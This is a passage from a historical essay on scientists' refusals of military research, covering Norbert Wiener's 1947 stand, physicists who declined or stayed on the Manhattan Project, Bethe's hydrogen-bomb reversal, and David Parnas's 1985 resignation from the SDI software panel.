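He then argued from the experience of the atomic scientists that a researcher who provides such information ends up handing unlimited power to the people he is least inclined to trust with it. In his later recollections he explained some of this distrust. The heads of the bomb programme had spent billions of dollars, and they would be in a much stronger position before Congress if they could say that the bomb had ended the war. He also suspected that some of them simply wanted to see their gadget work. These were an outsider's suspicions, since he had no detailed knowledge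 of the Manhattan Project. His more general worry, which did not depend on them, was that a few thousand people could now threaten millions with destruction at little immediate risk to themselves, whereas earlier great wars had needed the sustained will of millions.

Wiener's letter is weakest on missiles. He wrote that their only practical use was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that they gave no protection to civilians at home. He could imagine them only as "extending the kamikaze way of fighting to whole nations". But guided missiles can also shoot down bombers, and Boeing was developing an anti-aircraft missile at the time. Wiener had spent much of the war working on defence against bombers, and the mathematics he was withholding would have suited a defensive missile at least as well as an offensive one. If his objection was to killing civilians, he needed to know which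 sort of missile the engineer was working on, and he gave no sign of having asked.

The refusal was a formality, since the engineer could still apply to the government for the paper, but Wiener's statement about his future work went further. He wrote that he did not "expect to publish" such work, which is weaker than Triclot's claim that he swore not to publish it. But Wiener soon found that the letter committed him to more than he had foreseen.

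### The Harvard symposium

Wiener had agreed to speak at two meetings that winter. At the first, in Princeton, he lectured to mathematicians on the theory of prediction, explaining much of what he would not send to an engineer. He knew the material could have military uses, but he counted on the abstractness of his talk and his colleagues' inertia to keep anyone from using it that way quickly.

The second was a symposium on large calculating machines, held by Harvard and the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance from 7 to 10 January 1947. Before it took place, Wiener was invited to head or advise a computing project in California, after a former colleague had been putting his name forward without asking him. The project would come under the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, but Wiener thought it clear that the armed forces would take over its facilities for years. He declined, and recalled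 that the *Atlantic* letter had left him no alternative. He added that he would probably have declined anyway, because he did not fancy himself as an administrator and because the secrecy and the police examination of his opinions would have broken him within months.

Wiener had turned down one military connection and did not feel he could keep another. About two weeks before the symposium, he asked its organiser, Howard Aiken, to release him from his promise to speak, and he understood that there was time to take his name off the list. By Wiener's account, Aiken just crossed out his name on the printed programmes, which then went to the participants and the press. When reporters asked Wiener whether this was connected to his letter, he said it was. Aiken assumed that Wiener had set out to discredit him and turn the meeting into a scandal.

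Two records from the time are consistent with this story, but Wiener is the only source for the crossed-out programme and the quarrel with Aiken. *A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery*, a report signed with the initials of S. H. Caldwell, an MIT engineer who spoke at the meeting, gives the full programme and a list of those who registered. Wiener appears in neither. The meeting had 336 participants, and journalists from *Time*, *Newsweek* and the *New York Herald Tribune* registered, so reporters could have noticed a crossed-out name. The Harvard Crimson's article on the opening day, *Symposium of Calculator Experts Opens New Computator Laboratory*, mentions two speakers who were absent through sickness but does not mention Wiener.

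Wiener's withdrawal from the symposium is better evidence of his seriousness than the letter. He lost nothing by telling an engineer to write to the government, but by withdrawing he gave up a platform in a field he had helped to start and embarrassed himself in front of his colleagues.

### Fenwick's objection

The most searching criticism from that spring was James Fenwick's *Pure Science* (1947), a two-part article in the American Trotskyist paper *Labor Action*. Fenwick began by calling the letter the credo of an honest and courageous man, but in the second part, a week later, he criticized it thoroughly.

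Fenwick mainly argued that nobody can tell in advance which results will be useful to the military. If scientists ought to suppress information that might help to make weapons, they ought to suppress all new information. This is a strong objection to Wiener's commitment about future publications, because an abstract theorem may turn out to have a military use decades later. It is a much weaker objection to his refusal of the engineer's request. The engineer had told Wiener that he was working on controlled missiles, so Wiener did not have to predict how the information would be used.

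Fenwick also asked how anyone could oppose killing civilians with missiles and condone the same carnage by area bombing. In the letter, Wiener had refused to take any part in bombing defenceless peoples, whatever the means, so he had not condoned area bombing. Fenwick then asked why it should be moral to kill a civilian who has been put into uniform and immoral to kill one who has not. Wiener had relied on that distinction in the letter without defending it.

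On the question of blame, Fenwick pointed out that the scientists had brought fission to the military's attention and got the research programme adopted in spite of the bureaucrats in uniform. Wiener could have accepted most of this, since he had himself written that scientists put the power into other people's hands. That was why he wanted them to stop and think before they did it again.

Fenwick's underlying complaint was that one man acting on his conscience could not change how research was organised. He argued that science had become collective and expensive, and that only big business and government could pay for it, so Wiener's stand was bound to remain "a brave but utopian gesture". He thought only socialism would change this. One can reject that remedy and still think he described the problem correctly. Within months, Wiener was writing something similar about the problem.

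### The passage on suppression

In 1947 Wiener also wrote *Cybernetics*, which appeared the next year and gave its name to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He saw that fast computers, joined to artificial sense organs and motors, could run a factory with hardly any workers. In a passage from the introduction, *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) considered what people like him could do about a science with such possibilities for good and evil. He wrote that they could only hand it over to the world as it was, "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima".

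Wiener now ruled out suppressing the new techniques. They "belong to the age", he argued, and holding them back would only put their development "into the hands of the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". This reasoning resembles the race argument, but Wiener did not infer that scrupulous people should build the weapons first. He recommended that they explain to a large public where the work was heading, and that they confine their efforts to fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology and psychology. Some colleagues hoped that a better understanding of man and society would outweigh what the new science was adding to the concentration of power, but Wiener called this "a very slight hope".

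The history of the wartime report makes it difficult to reconcile the passage with the letter by saying that the letter was about weapons data and the book about a general science. The report was itself general science, and one of Wiener's aims in *Cybernetics* was to explain its ideas to more people than had been able to read it. In 1949 the Technology Press and Wiley published the report as an ordinary book and added "with Engineering Applications" to the title, according to the reference list of an article by Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015). The man from Boeing could then have bought a copy, about three years after Wiener had rejoiced that his material was hard to get. This did not strictly break the undertaking in the letter, which covered only future work, but it is hard to reconcile with the reasons he had given.

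Wiener recalled that he had considered claiming a right of personal secrecy to match the government's. He gave this up after some time because he thought other people were bound to have the same ideas, perhaps with less attention to the social dangers. So he decided to move from the greatest secrecy to the greatest publicity. He had also come to doubt that any important secret could last. Armies expect an enemy to break their ciphers in hours, weeks or perhaps a year, and he did not see why the secret of the bomb should last longer. Triclot gives the same order of events and calls the resulting position fragile. If an invention belongs to its time and someone else would soon have made it, it is unclear what special responsibility the inventor has for it.

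Wiener refused a missile engineer's request, and he would not run a computing project for the armed forces or speak at a Navy meeting. In the letter he had argued both that he should not take part in such work and that withholding his knowledge would prevent harm. By the end of 1947 he had largely abandoned the second argument and had stopped trying to keep his ideas from people who might misuse them, but he still would not take part.

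### Unions and managers

Wiener tried to carry out the second half of his programme, warning the public. He believed that the automatic factory would do to routine mental work what the steam shovel had done to digging, and leave the average person with nothing to sell that anyone would want. He went first to the trade unions. One or two senior people in the CIO, a large American federation of unions, gave him what he called a very intelligent and sympathetic hearing, but neither he nor they could take the matter further. He thought union officials knew a great deal about wages and shop-floor disputes but were unprepared for larger questions about the future of labour.

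He got further with Walter Reuther, the leader of the United Automobile Workers. They corresponded for several years, and Reuther offered to publicise his ideas in the union's journals. According to Triclot, the two men considered setting up a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists on technological change, but never did.

Managers were more receptive than Wiener had expected. He spoke about the automatic factory to a society of managers in the winter of 1949 and to a meeting of mechanical engineers in December 1952, and found the second audience much larger and far more aware of the social problems. In 1950 he had predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". A few years later he thought it quite possible that automation had come at the right time, since fewer young people wanted unskilled factory work, and he took some credit for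 the healthier atmosphere. His evidence was mostly the mood at these meetings. He does not seem to have worried that lectures on how to automate a factory could also help people who wanted to do it.

### What the refusal cost

Wiener also resolved to keep his own research away from war. Triclot writes that Wiener left computing, where most of the money came from the military or connected agencies, and worked on prostheses for disabled people. Conway and Siegelman trace modern artificial limbs to his prototype, the Boston Arm, and note that some of these limbs have restored mobility to wounded soldiers. Wiener also studied the nervous system with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in Mexico, and analysed brain waves with scientists from MIT and the Massachusetts General Hospital.

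The report on the Harvard symposium shows how much of the computing work he was leaving was military. In an appendix, J. H. Curtiss of the National Bureau of Standards listed the computers that the American government owned, had on loan or was paying for. Eight of the ten entries came under the War or Navy Departments. The exceptions were a machine for aeronautical research and one for the census. Eastman Kodak and the University of California at Berkeley were building computers without federal money, so a civilian career in the field was possible, but few places offered one. At MIT, too, a laboratory was building a computer for the Navy, for use in a guided-missile flight simulator, in the same month that the *Atlantic* published Wiener's letter.

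Other sciences were in much the same position. In October 1946 remarks reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, the physicist Philip Morrison said that the armed services had wholly or partly supported half the papers at a recent American Physical Society meeting. Some schools got ninety per cent of their research support from the Navy. Morrison thought this was wrong and dangerous, but also that a physicist offered a nice contract "would be more than human to refuse". His colleagues needed accelerators and reactors that no university could afford by itself. Wiener, a mathematician with a chair at MIT, could go on working with much less.

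In August 1947, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published a discussion of whether military support endangered American science, with contributors including the physicist Louis Ridenour and Einstein (Ridenour and Einstein, 1947, *Military support of American science, a danger?*). Wiener's article in the same issue made clear in its title that he thought the armed services were "not fit almoners for education and science". He returned to his protest in the *Bulletin* the following year with "A Rebellious Scientist after Two Years".

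Over time he complained less about particular weapons and more about what military money did to scientists. In *Cybernetics*, as quoted in Links' *The socialism of Norbert Wiener*, he wrote that a blend of "wheedling, bribery, and intimidation" would induce a young scientist to work on missiles or the atomic bomb. According to Time's *The Danger of Importance*, he told an audience at Wabash College in Indiana that the scientist's new importance could endanger his intellectual health. The war had swept young men into urgent projects before they were ready to work freely on their own. This complaint develops the letter's argument about divided and secret work, and it applies to harmless projects as much as to dangerous ones.

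Wiener kept his professorship and his fame, so he lost little personally. His withdrawal may have done more harm to cybernetics, whose vocabulary spread through many fields but which never became an established discipline in the United States. Triclot attributes this mainly to its many diverging research programmes, but he also thinks Wiener's quarrel with military science is a necessary part of the explanation for why artificial intelligence and cybernetics separated in the mid-1950s. If he is right, Wiener's withdrawal from computing had something like the effect Wiener had predicted for suppression, because it left the subject to people who objected less to military funding.

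## Who else refused to build nuclear weapons, and why did most stay?

Lise Meitner, Franco Rasetti and Isidor Rabi, the physicists whom writers most often name alongside Rotblat, all turned down invitations to wartime atomic work. Like Wiener, they had no post on a weapons project to give up. Meitner's case is simple, but Rasetti's and Rabi's are more complicated than this summary suggests.

### Three physicists who declined

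Meitner had fled Nazi Germany and had as much cause as Szilard to fear a German bomb, but she would not go to Los Alamos. Her biographer Ruth Lewin Sime, quoted in Peace Magazine's *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb*, thought the refusal came from "a deep revulsion". Meitner does not seem to have given any reasoning about who would win the race or who would replace her. According to the National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project*, she continued to avoid any connection with the bomb after the war. Some people think this made it easier for her to accept that Otto Hahn alone received the Nobel Prize for fission.

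Rasetti's reasons are harder to establish. In October 1934 he, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues in Rome had found that slowing neutrons makes them far better at causing nuclear reactions, the principle behind most reactors. By 1942 he was teaching at Laval University in Quebec. The offer he refused came from a British team in Montreal led by the physicist Hans von Halban, not from Los Alamos. The British programme later merged with the American one, as University Affairs' *Rediscovering a secret science lab* recounts, so the usual claim that Rasetti turned down the Manhattan Project is only loosely true.

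The physicist Saverio Braccini, who co-wrote a biography of Rasetti, gives a dramatic account of Rasetti's refusal in uniaktuell's *A nuclear explosion in the soul*. Braccini says the team offered Rasetti a high salary and a prominent position, even though, as an Italian, he was an enemy alien. When the discussion had gone on too long, Rasetti told them, "My answer is NO and it is final!" Rasetti's own account is much less dramatic. In *Interview with Franco Rasetti* (Goodstein, 2002), which the archivist Judith Goodstein recorded in 1982, he said that he didn't want to join, that nobody pressured him, "and that was that".

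Rasetti certainly objected to the bomb right after the war. Braccini quotes him writing then, "I have been so disgusted with the latest applications of physics", and he thanked God that he had had nothing to do with them. He may well have objected in 1942 too, but his 1982 interview with Goodstein does not confirm it. He gave her no moral reason for refusing. He told her that he had never felt very strongly about controversial subjects, and that Laval had been an excellent place to spend the war because one was under no pressure from either side. On that evidence alone, he might simply have wanted to be left in peace.

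Rasetti's break with physics also took longer than Braccini implies. Braccini writes that he stopped all his neutron research at once and turned to trilobites, a group of extinct sea creatures on which he became a leading authority. But Rasetti told Goodstein that he had taught a very successful course on nuclear physics in St Louis in the autumn of 1947, and he held a chair of physics at Johns Hopkins University until 1970. Although he had stayed out of the bomb project, he broke down in 1973, aged 72, and was in a psychiatric hospital in Florence, crying out about the bomb. He blamed himself for the experiments he had done in Rome out of curiosity, before anyone knew of fission.

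Rasetti's refusal probably hurt the Montreal team somewhat, since specialists were scarce and many were already working for the Americans. However, he recalled that Bruno Pontecorvo, who had been his assistant at Laval for a year, joined the team.

Rabi turned down a post at Los Alamos but did not reject the bomb project itself. In 1943 he was associate director of the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which developed radar despite its name. Oppenheimer offered him the same rank at Los Alamos. Lamperti quotes Rabi's later explanation that he was very serious about the war and that "We could lose it with insufficient radar." The bomb still looked unlikely to succeed. Rabi also had family reasons, because his wife did not want to go and they thought the move would be bad for their children.

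Rabi also disliked bombing. He traced this to photographs of a Shanghai suburb that the Japanese had bombed in the early 1930s, and he objected that a bomb "falls on the just and the unjust". But he admitted he hadn't minded so much when the victims were Germans, and he knew his radar helped bomb German cities. He also accepted that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had helped end the war quickly.

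These are recollections from long afterwards. The best evidence from the time is a letter Oppenheimer wrote to Rabi on 26 February 1943, printed in Oppenheimer's *Letters and Recollections* (1980). Oppenheimer said that he might take a different stand if he believed, as Rabi did, that the project was "the culmination of three centuries of physics". To him it was mainly the wartime development of "a military weapon of some consequence", and he thought the Nazis left them no choice. Rabi had evidently been troubled by what physics was leading to. Oppenheimer also acknowledged Rabi's "good personal reasons" for staying away, and did not mention radar.

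Oppenheimer then asked Rabi, "within the limits set by your own conscience", to attend a conference on the physics of the bomb that April and to persuade Hans Bethe and the physicist Robert Bacher to join the project. Both men joined, though the letter cannot show how much Rabi influenced them. Rabi reluctantly became a visiting consultant, free to come and go under a rare exception to the security rules. According to *I.I. Rabi*, a profile on the website Atomic Archive, Groves made a special effort to have Rabi at Los Alamos in the days before the first test to steady Oppenheimer.

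Before the laboratory opened, Rabi had also helped it by opposing the Army's plan to put the scientists in uniform. At the end of January 1943 Rabi, backed by Bacher and two others, drew up what he called indispensable conditions for success, including that the laboratory be civilian and that the scientists decide what security measures it needed. Oppenheimer warned the government that, because of "the solidarity of physicists", the MIT men would stay away without these terms and others who had agreed to come might reconsider. The Army put off commissioning the scientists until 1944 at the earliest, and never did so.

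Physicists therefore had bargaining power in 1943 and knew they had it. They used it to set conditions on how they would work, and Oppenheimer wanted those conditions met because he expected the bomb to take longer otherwise. None of the conditions concerned what the government would do with the bomb, or what would happen to the project if Germany was no longer trying to build one.

### Was Rotblat the only scientist to leave?

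Lamperti writes that Rotblat "was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds", and many other writers make the same claim. The claim leaves out people who never joined and people who protested from inside but stayed. It must also refer to the time before Hiroshima, because many scientists returned to their universities after the war, for various reasons.

The main evidence is that nobody who was there remembered another case. Robert Wilson, a young physicist who headed a division at Los Alamos, was interviewed for *Day After Trinity*, a documentary about Oppenheimer transcribed by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting. He said he knew of nobody who had left, or suggested leaving, when Germany fell, but allowed that there might have been someone he didn't know about.

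In fact Rotblat had left some months earlier, and Wilson had overlooked him. Rotblat had worked at the cyclotron, which was Wilson's responsibility. If Wilson could miss why someone left his own group, his memory cannot rule out a second case elsewhere in so large a project. Rotblat's colleagues gossiped about his departure, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, but the official explanation was his worry about his wife. If anyone else left for reasons of conscience but gave a family reason, the files would show only the family reason.

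Rotblat seems to be the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. The people named alongside him, such as the three in Mental Floss' *I Will Have Nothing to Do with a Bomb!*, declined to join. The phrase "on moral grounds" needs some care, though, since the news about Germany prompted him to leave.

### Why the others stayed

Rotblat wondered why most of his colleagues stayed. According to Underwood's summary in *Joseph Rotblat*, he thought some were curious to know whether the theory would prove right, and some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others, he thought, agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers if they said so. In his 1985 essay, Rotblat added that most of his colleagues had few scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use what they made.

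Wilson, who had been a pacifist, does not fit this last description. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Conscience of a Physicist* (1970), he recalled that as a graduate student at Berkeley he had thought the European war evil and likely to enrich only munitions makers. He later came to believe that a German victory could bring a thousand years of dark ages, and he still thought the cause just when he spoke to the film-makers. But he could not explain why he had carried on after Germany surrendered. He said that, by everything he believed before, during and after the war, he should have walked away. In a 1970 commemoration of the first bomb test, which Lamperti quotes, he said of leaving that "the thought never occurred" to him, and that as far as he knew none of his friends had raised the question either.

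That is hard to reconcile with something else he remembered. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he described putting up notices around the laboratory for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget" (the bomb). The title made fun of solemn lectures his group had attended at Princeton. Oppenheimer warned him that Army intelligence would make trouble for him. Wilson replied that it was none of their business and held the meeting anyway, in the cyclotron building. He estimated the attendance at perhaps twenty in this interview and between thirty and fifty in the film. They had what he called a pretty intense discussion of why they were still making a bomb when the war was virtually won.

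Wilson thought this happened between January and April 1945, which may explain the contradiction. By the time Germany surrendered in May, the people most likely to ask whether to stop had already asked and found an answer, so they did not raise the question again.

Oppenheimer came to the meeting, dominated it, and made most of the case for continuing. He argued that the delegates due to meet in San Francisco on 25 April to found the United Nations would design the peace badly if they didn't know that atomic bombs were possible. Wilson's group distrusted the military and thought it might well keep an untested weapon secret after the war. They therefore agreed to build the bomb and demonstrate it so that the world would know. Wilson said they went back to work as hard as they could.

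This argument for continuing did not depend on Germany, but it came with a deadline, which the laboratory missed. The delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, three weeks before the test in New Mexico. Nobody seems to have called another meeting. The scientists had replaced one condition for taking part with another, and when the new condition also failed, they were within weeks of finishing. Wilson himself called what they had agreed a "rationalization".

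They had also agreed to a demonstration, which they had no power to arrange. Wilson wanted the government to show the bomb to the Japanese over an uninhabited area. In an interview quoted in Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019), he said he felt betrayed when it was used on Japan without discussion or a peaceful demonstration. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the scientific side of the ALSOS mission, had an earlier warning, in a conversation from early 1945 that Lamperti retells. Goudsmit told the officer accompanying him that it was wonderful the Germans had no bomb, since now the Americans would not have to use theirs. The officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they were going to use it. Many scientists had private conditions for working on the bomb that the people they worked for had never accepted.

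Oppenheimer's younger brother Frank, also a physicist on the project, gave the film-makers a less flattering explanation. He said most of the fervour had been anti-fascist and directed at Germany, but when Germany surrendered "nobody slowed up one little bit". (Lamperti attributes this remark to Wilson, but the transcript shows that Frank Oppenheimer said it.) Frank denied that they had kept going because of Japan. "The machinery had caught us in its trap", he said, and they were anxious to see the bomb work.

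Frank Oppenheimer's account supports Rotblat's point about curiosity, though he was describing momentum as much as a wish to know. His brother Robert said more generally that when you see something "technically sweet," you go ahead with it and argue about what to do with it only after it has succeeded. He added that he did not think anybody had opposed making the atomic bomb. Recruiters had appealed to the same feeling from the start. Glenn Seaborg, who led chemists working on plutonium, told candidates that the work was more important than the discovery of electricity, and said this almost always persuaded them to join.

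Life at Los Alamos made it harder still to stop and think. The average age was 29, and Wilson was about 27 when Oppenheimer recruited him. Others from Wilson's Princeton project came too, since it was closing and Oppenheimer wanted the whole group of about twenty. Scientists lived behind barbed wire in a town of 6,000 people, with their mail censored, and could not tell their families what they were doing. Some of the technical staff were soldiers and could not resign. According to the film's narrator, the laboratory switched to six-day weeks shortly after American intelligence learned, in late 1944, that the German effort had failed. Wilson remembered working almost every night until he nearly dropped, and most of the weekend.

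Secrecy explains less than one might expect about why most scientists stayed. It delayed news about Germany and kept them from asking outsiders for advice. But by May 1945 everyone knew that Germany had lost, and anyone at the site who wanted to question whether to keep working could raise it with colleagues. Niels Bohr talked about little except the world after the war, and Wilson called him almost the conscience of the project.

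Wilson found it harder to raise such questions with Oppenheimer. When he asked early on why the Russians had no part in the project, Oppenheimer changed the subject, as he generally did when Wilson brought up politics or morals. Wilson guessed that Oppenheimer was afraid of eavesdroppers, or did not want to risk his position for a sophomoric discussion with some kid. Wilson admired him too much to press the point. He thought of Oppenheimer as a great hero and said he always felt about a foot taller in his company. For someone who felt that way, leaving would have meant letting down Oppenheimer as well as his own group, a difficulty that Rotblat, who answered to Chadwick, did not face.

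The leaders of the bomb project once agreed in advance on a reason to stop. In the summer of 1942, some calculations suggested that an atomic explosion might set off an uncontrolled reaction in the atmosphere, and Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the research in Chicago. According to the editors of Oppenheimer's letters, the two agreed to stop the project unless further calculations conclusively ruled this out. The results satisfied them. No one made a similar plan to stop if the danger that had brought most of the scientists into the project disappeared. When it did in 1945, each person would have had to decide alone that this was the moment to stop.

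There is less evidence of career worries than of the other reasons Rotblat gave for scientists staying. Wilson did not mention any, and people had little reason to admit them afterwards.

Some of those who stayed thought the work was right. A scientist who had joined to help win the war, rather than only to deter Hitler, still had a reason to continue in May 1945, because the war with Japan was killing great numbers of people. Françoise Ulam, who lived at Los Alamos, told the film-makers she had wanted the test to succeed because it would help to end the war. A bomb scientist quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Goal of Peace* recalled, "To stop this slaughter nothing seemed too terrible", though he regretted that nobody had tried a demonstration first.

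This is a serious argument, and Rotblat's reasoning does not refute it, because he had only ever wanted a bomb as a deterrent. Someone who believed that finishing a month sooner would save tens of thousands of lives had reason to think leaving was self-indulgent. Lamperti replies that Japan was already defeated and that the bomb did not win the war. Historians still disagree about how much the bombs hastened the surrender. The scientists could not have settled the question from New Mexico, and most relied on what the government told them about Japan, as they had with Germany.

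### Hans Bethe refuses and returns

In the second part of *The Day after Trinity*, a film about Oppenheimer (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), Bethe said that after Hiroshima he first felt fulfilment that years of work had contributed to the war, then shock at what he and his colleagues had done, and then a conviction that it should not be done again.

Teller asked Bethe in 1949 to work on the hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic bomb sets off a much larger explosion in heavy hydrogen, and Bethe was tempted. In his 1954 testimony, Bethe described long and difficult conversations with the physicist Victor Weisskopf, who made him picture a war fought with such weapons. They agreed that even if their side won, the world afterwards would not be the one they wanted to preserve. Bethe told Teller he would not join the project.

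Many others shared his view. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisory committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously recommended against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Rabi was a member, and this time he readily gave a moral reason. In a separate statement, which Lamperti quotes, he and Fermi called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the President to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it, and argued that the United States could detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. Truman rejected the committee's advice and announced at the end of January 1950 that the work would go ahead.

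Bethe took his case to the public only after this. In a radio discussion on 26 February, printed that April in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950), he said he had opposed talking about the bomb before the decision because this would tell the Russians that Americans thought it feasible and more or less force them to build one too. Now that the secret was out, he wanted the debate held quickly, before military plans came to depend on the weapon. He thought this had already happened with the atomic bomb, which the country could hardly give up any more. His reasons for keeping quiet were sensible, but they meant that his public argument came too late to affect Truman's decision.

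Most of what he said on the programme was about scale. He took a hydrogen bomb to be a thousand times as powerful as the existing atomic bomb, for the sake of argument, and said that it would destroy things ten times as far away. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage, $r$, grows roughly as the cube root of the energy released, $Y$, so that

$$r \propto Y^{1/3},\qquad \text{area destroyed} \propto r^2 \propto Y^{2/3}$$

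A thousandfold increase in energy therefore multiplies the area by a hundred, and one bomb could destroy Greater New York. Heat carries further than blast, and Frederick Seitz, another physicist on the programme, estimated that it would cause severe burns out to twenty miles, compared with about two-thirds of a mile at Hiroshima. Bethe also warned that radioactive carbon from many such explosions could poison the air for five thousand years and perhaps make life impossible. Szilard, another participant, agreed but said this would take a very large number of bombs.

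Bethe told listeners that nobody yet knew how to make the weapon, or whether it could be made. When he joined the work that summer, after the Korean War began, he still hoped to prove it impossible. He gave up that hope in 1951, when Teller found a promising design that built on an idea of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Bethe spent much of 1952 at Los Alamos, and the United States tested the design that November.

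He explained more fully why he had gone back in a 1968 interview with *The New York Times Magazine*. He said the Korean War had made it look as if the Cold War was about to become a real one. He also thought that somebody else would work on the bomb if he did not, and that he might still be a force for disarmament from inside Los Alamos. This had all seemed quite logical to him, he said, but he sometimes wished he were "a more consistent idealist".

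Bethe had good reason to be uneasy about changing his mind. The Korean War and Teller's design were relevant to whether the Soviet Union might get the hydrogen bomb and what it might do with it. They did not change what he and Weisskopf had agreed about the world after a war fought with hydrogen bombs, or what one bomb would do to New York. If those were reasons enough to refuse in 1949, they still were in 1951. It seems more likely that his refusal had always depended partly on his belief that the bomb might never work, in which case refusing put the country at little risk. Once he believed it would work, he had to choose between his horror of the bomb and his fear that only the Soviet Union would have it.

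Bethe spent much of his later life advising on and arguing for arms control. In 1995, fifty years after Hiroshima, he published an open letter calling on scientists in all countries to "cease and desist" from creating, developing, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons. He was 89 and one of the last surviving leaders of wartime Los Alamos. He wrote that individual scientists could influence the outcome by withholding their skills, whether or not governments agreed to stop.

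He had not believed this about himself in 1950, when he expected somebody else to do the work if he refused. By 1995 the Soviet Union was gone and both sides were dismantling warheads, so refusing no longer meant leaving a rival ahead. He also appealed to everyone who might do the work. If they all refused, nobody would be left to replace them, but a single scientist reading the letter could not know how many others would refuse.

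## What happened when scientists refused missile-defence work in the 1980s?

In the summer of 1985, ten years before Bethe's open letter, American physicists circulated a pledge to take no money for missile-defence research. They announced how many people had signed it, which showed physicists how many of their colleagues would refuse. That same summer, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a government panel on the programme and published his reasons. Parnas and many of the physicists objected mainly that the system would not work, which had been at most a secondary reason in the earlier cases.

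### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), popularly known as Star Wars. Its planners envisioned a network of sensors and weapons, many of them in space, that would shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. Computers would have to detect a launch, work out where each missile was heading, tell warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and check whether it had hit. An attack might last only half an hour, so people would have little time to intervene. Nobody could test the software under real conditions without a nuclear attack.

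Parnas taught at the University of Victoria in Canada, but he was an American citizen with a security clearance who had advised the Navy since the early 1970s and helped write software for one of its attack aircraft. In May 1985 the SDI office asked him to join a panel on computing for "battle management", at $1,000 a day. Mohr's *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985), in The New York Times, reported that he decided to resign after attending the panel's first meeting and thinking the problem through. He resigned on 28 June. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* said he was the first scientist hired by the office who was known to have quit.

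Parnas sent eight short essays with his letter, and newspapers covered the story within two weeks. In December he repeated his argument to a Congressional committee, as Gordon reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (1985).

### Why Parnas did not trust the software

Parnas published the essays as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He wrote that he did not object to weapons work in general and that his conclusions came from twenty years of research on software.

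He began with why software is less reliable than other things engineers build. Continuous functions describe most traditional engineering products, so a small change in the input causes a correspondingly small change in the output. An engineer who has tested a beam under two loads can be fairly sure how it will behave under a load in between. A digital system jumps between separate states, and a test of one state may reveal nothing about the next. Engineers can test every state if there are only a few, and they can manage computer hardware because it consists of many copies of small circuits. Software has an enormous number of states and little repetition. A program that stores just 100 independent yes-or-no values has

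$$2^{100}\approx 1.3\times 10^{30}$$

possible states. Checking a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years, and real programs store far more than 100 values.

Programmers cope by trial and error. They release a program when new errors turn up slowly enough, and keep repairing it while people use it. Parnas described programmers flying to Navy ships by helicopter, and notes about debugging on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. He thought software became reliable only through this kind of repair.

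The programmers of a missile-defence system would not know how the enemy's warheads and decoys behaved, and the enemy could change that behaviour on the day of the attack. The attack would knock out parts of the network, and nobody could predict which. The program would have to meet strict deadlines without anyone knowing the heaviest load it might face. It would also be larger than any program ever attempted, with many components that different groups would keep changing. Designers had coped with some of these difficulties before by testing under realistic conditions and repairing what failed. But the first realistic test of a missile defence would be the war itself, which would end before anyone could fix a bug.

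Parnas then considered possible remedies, including better software engineering, his own field. In 1977 two Navy laboratories had asked him to rebuild an existing program with the best academic methods. They expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still unfinished in 1985. He had found that the methods reduced errors without eliminating them, and that they worked best for people who had already built something similar, but nobody had built anything like SDI. He wrote that he could not do the job even with all the resources he wanted, and he did not expect twenty more years of research to change that.

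Another remedy was program verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and SDI would need one several orders of magnitude larger. Better tools might remove that limit, but his second objection is harder to answer. A proof cannot show that the specification itself is right, and nobody could write a trustworthy one for a battle against unknown weapons. The same objection applied to "automatic programming", in which a computer writes the program from a specification.

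Parnas was no more hopeful about artificial intelligence. Some people used the term for any program that solved a problem previously thought to need human intelligence. He admired some of this work, but found that each program relied on ordinary methods fitted to its own problem, so there was no general technique to borrow. Others meant the method of asking human experts for their rules of thumb and turning these into a program. He thought this dangerous because the experts' rules were inconsistent and incomplete, and programmers added a rule whenever a case went wrong, until nobody could predict what the program would do. He also thought some of SDI's tasks had no experts to ask, because he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. These criticisms concern the rule-based programs of the 1980s and do not carry over directly to systems that learn from data,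 although those systems would also need realistic tests before anyone could trust them with a war.

### What the programme's defenders replied

Commander James Offutt, the Navy officer to whom Parnas had addressed his resignation, conceded to Mohr that current techniques probably would not produce reliable programs, but said the panel's job was to find new ones. He was convinced that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. Charles Seitz, a Caltech computer scientist on the same panel, told the Los Angeles Times that he was undecided about whether the system was feasible. The SDI office kept looking for methods. In December, the Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* presented the results of a study meant to evaluate the battle-management problem and recommend research on it.

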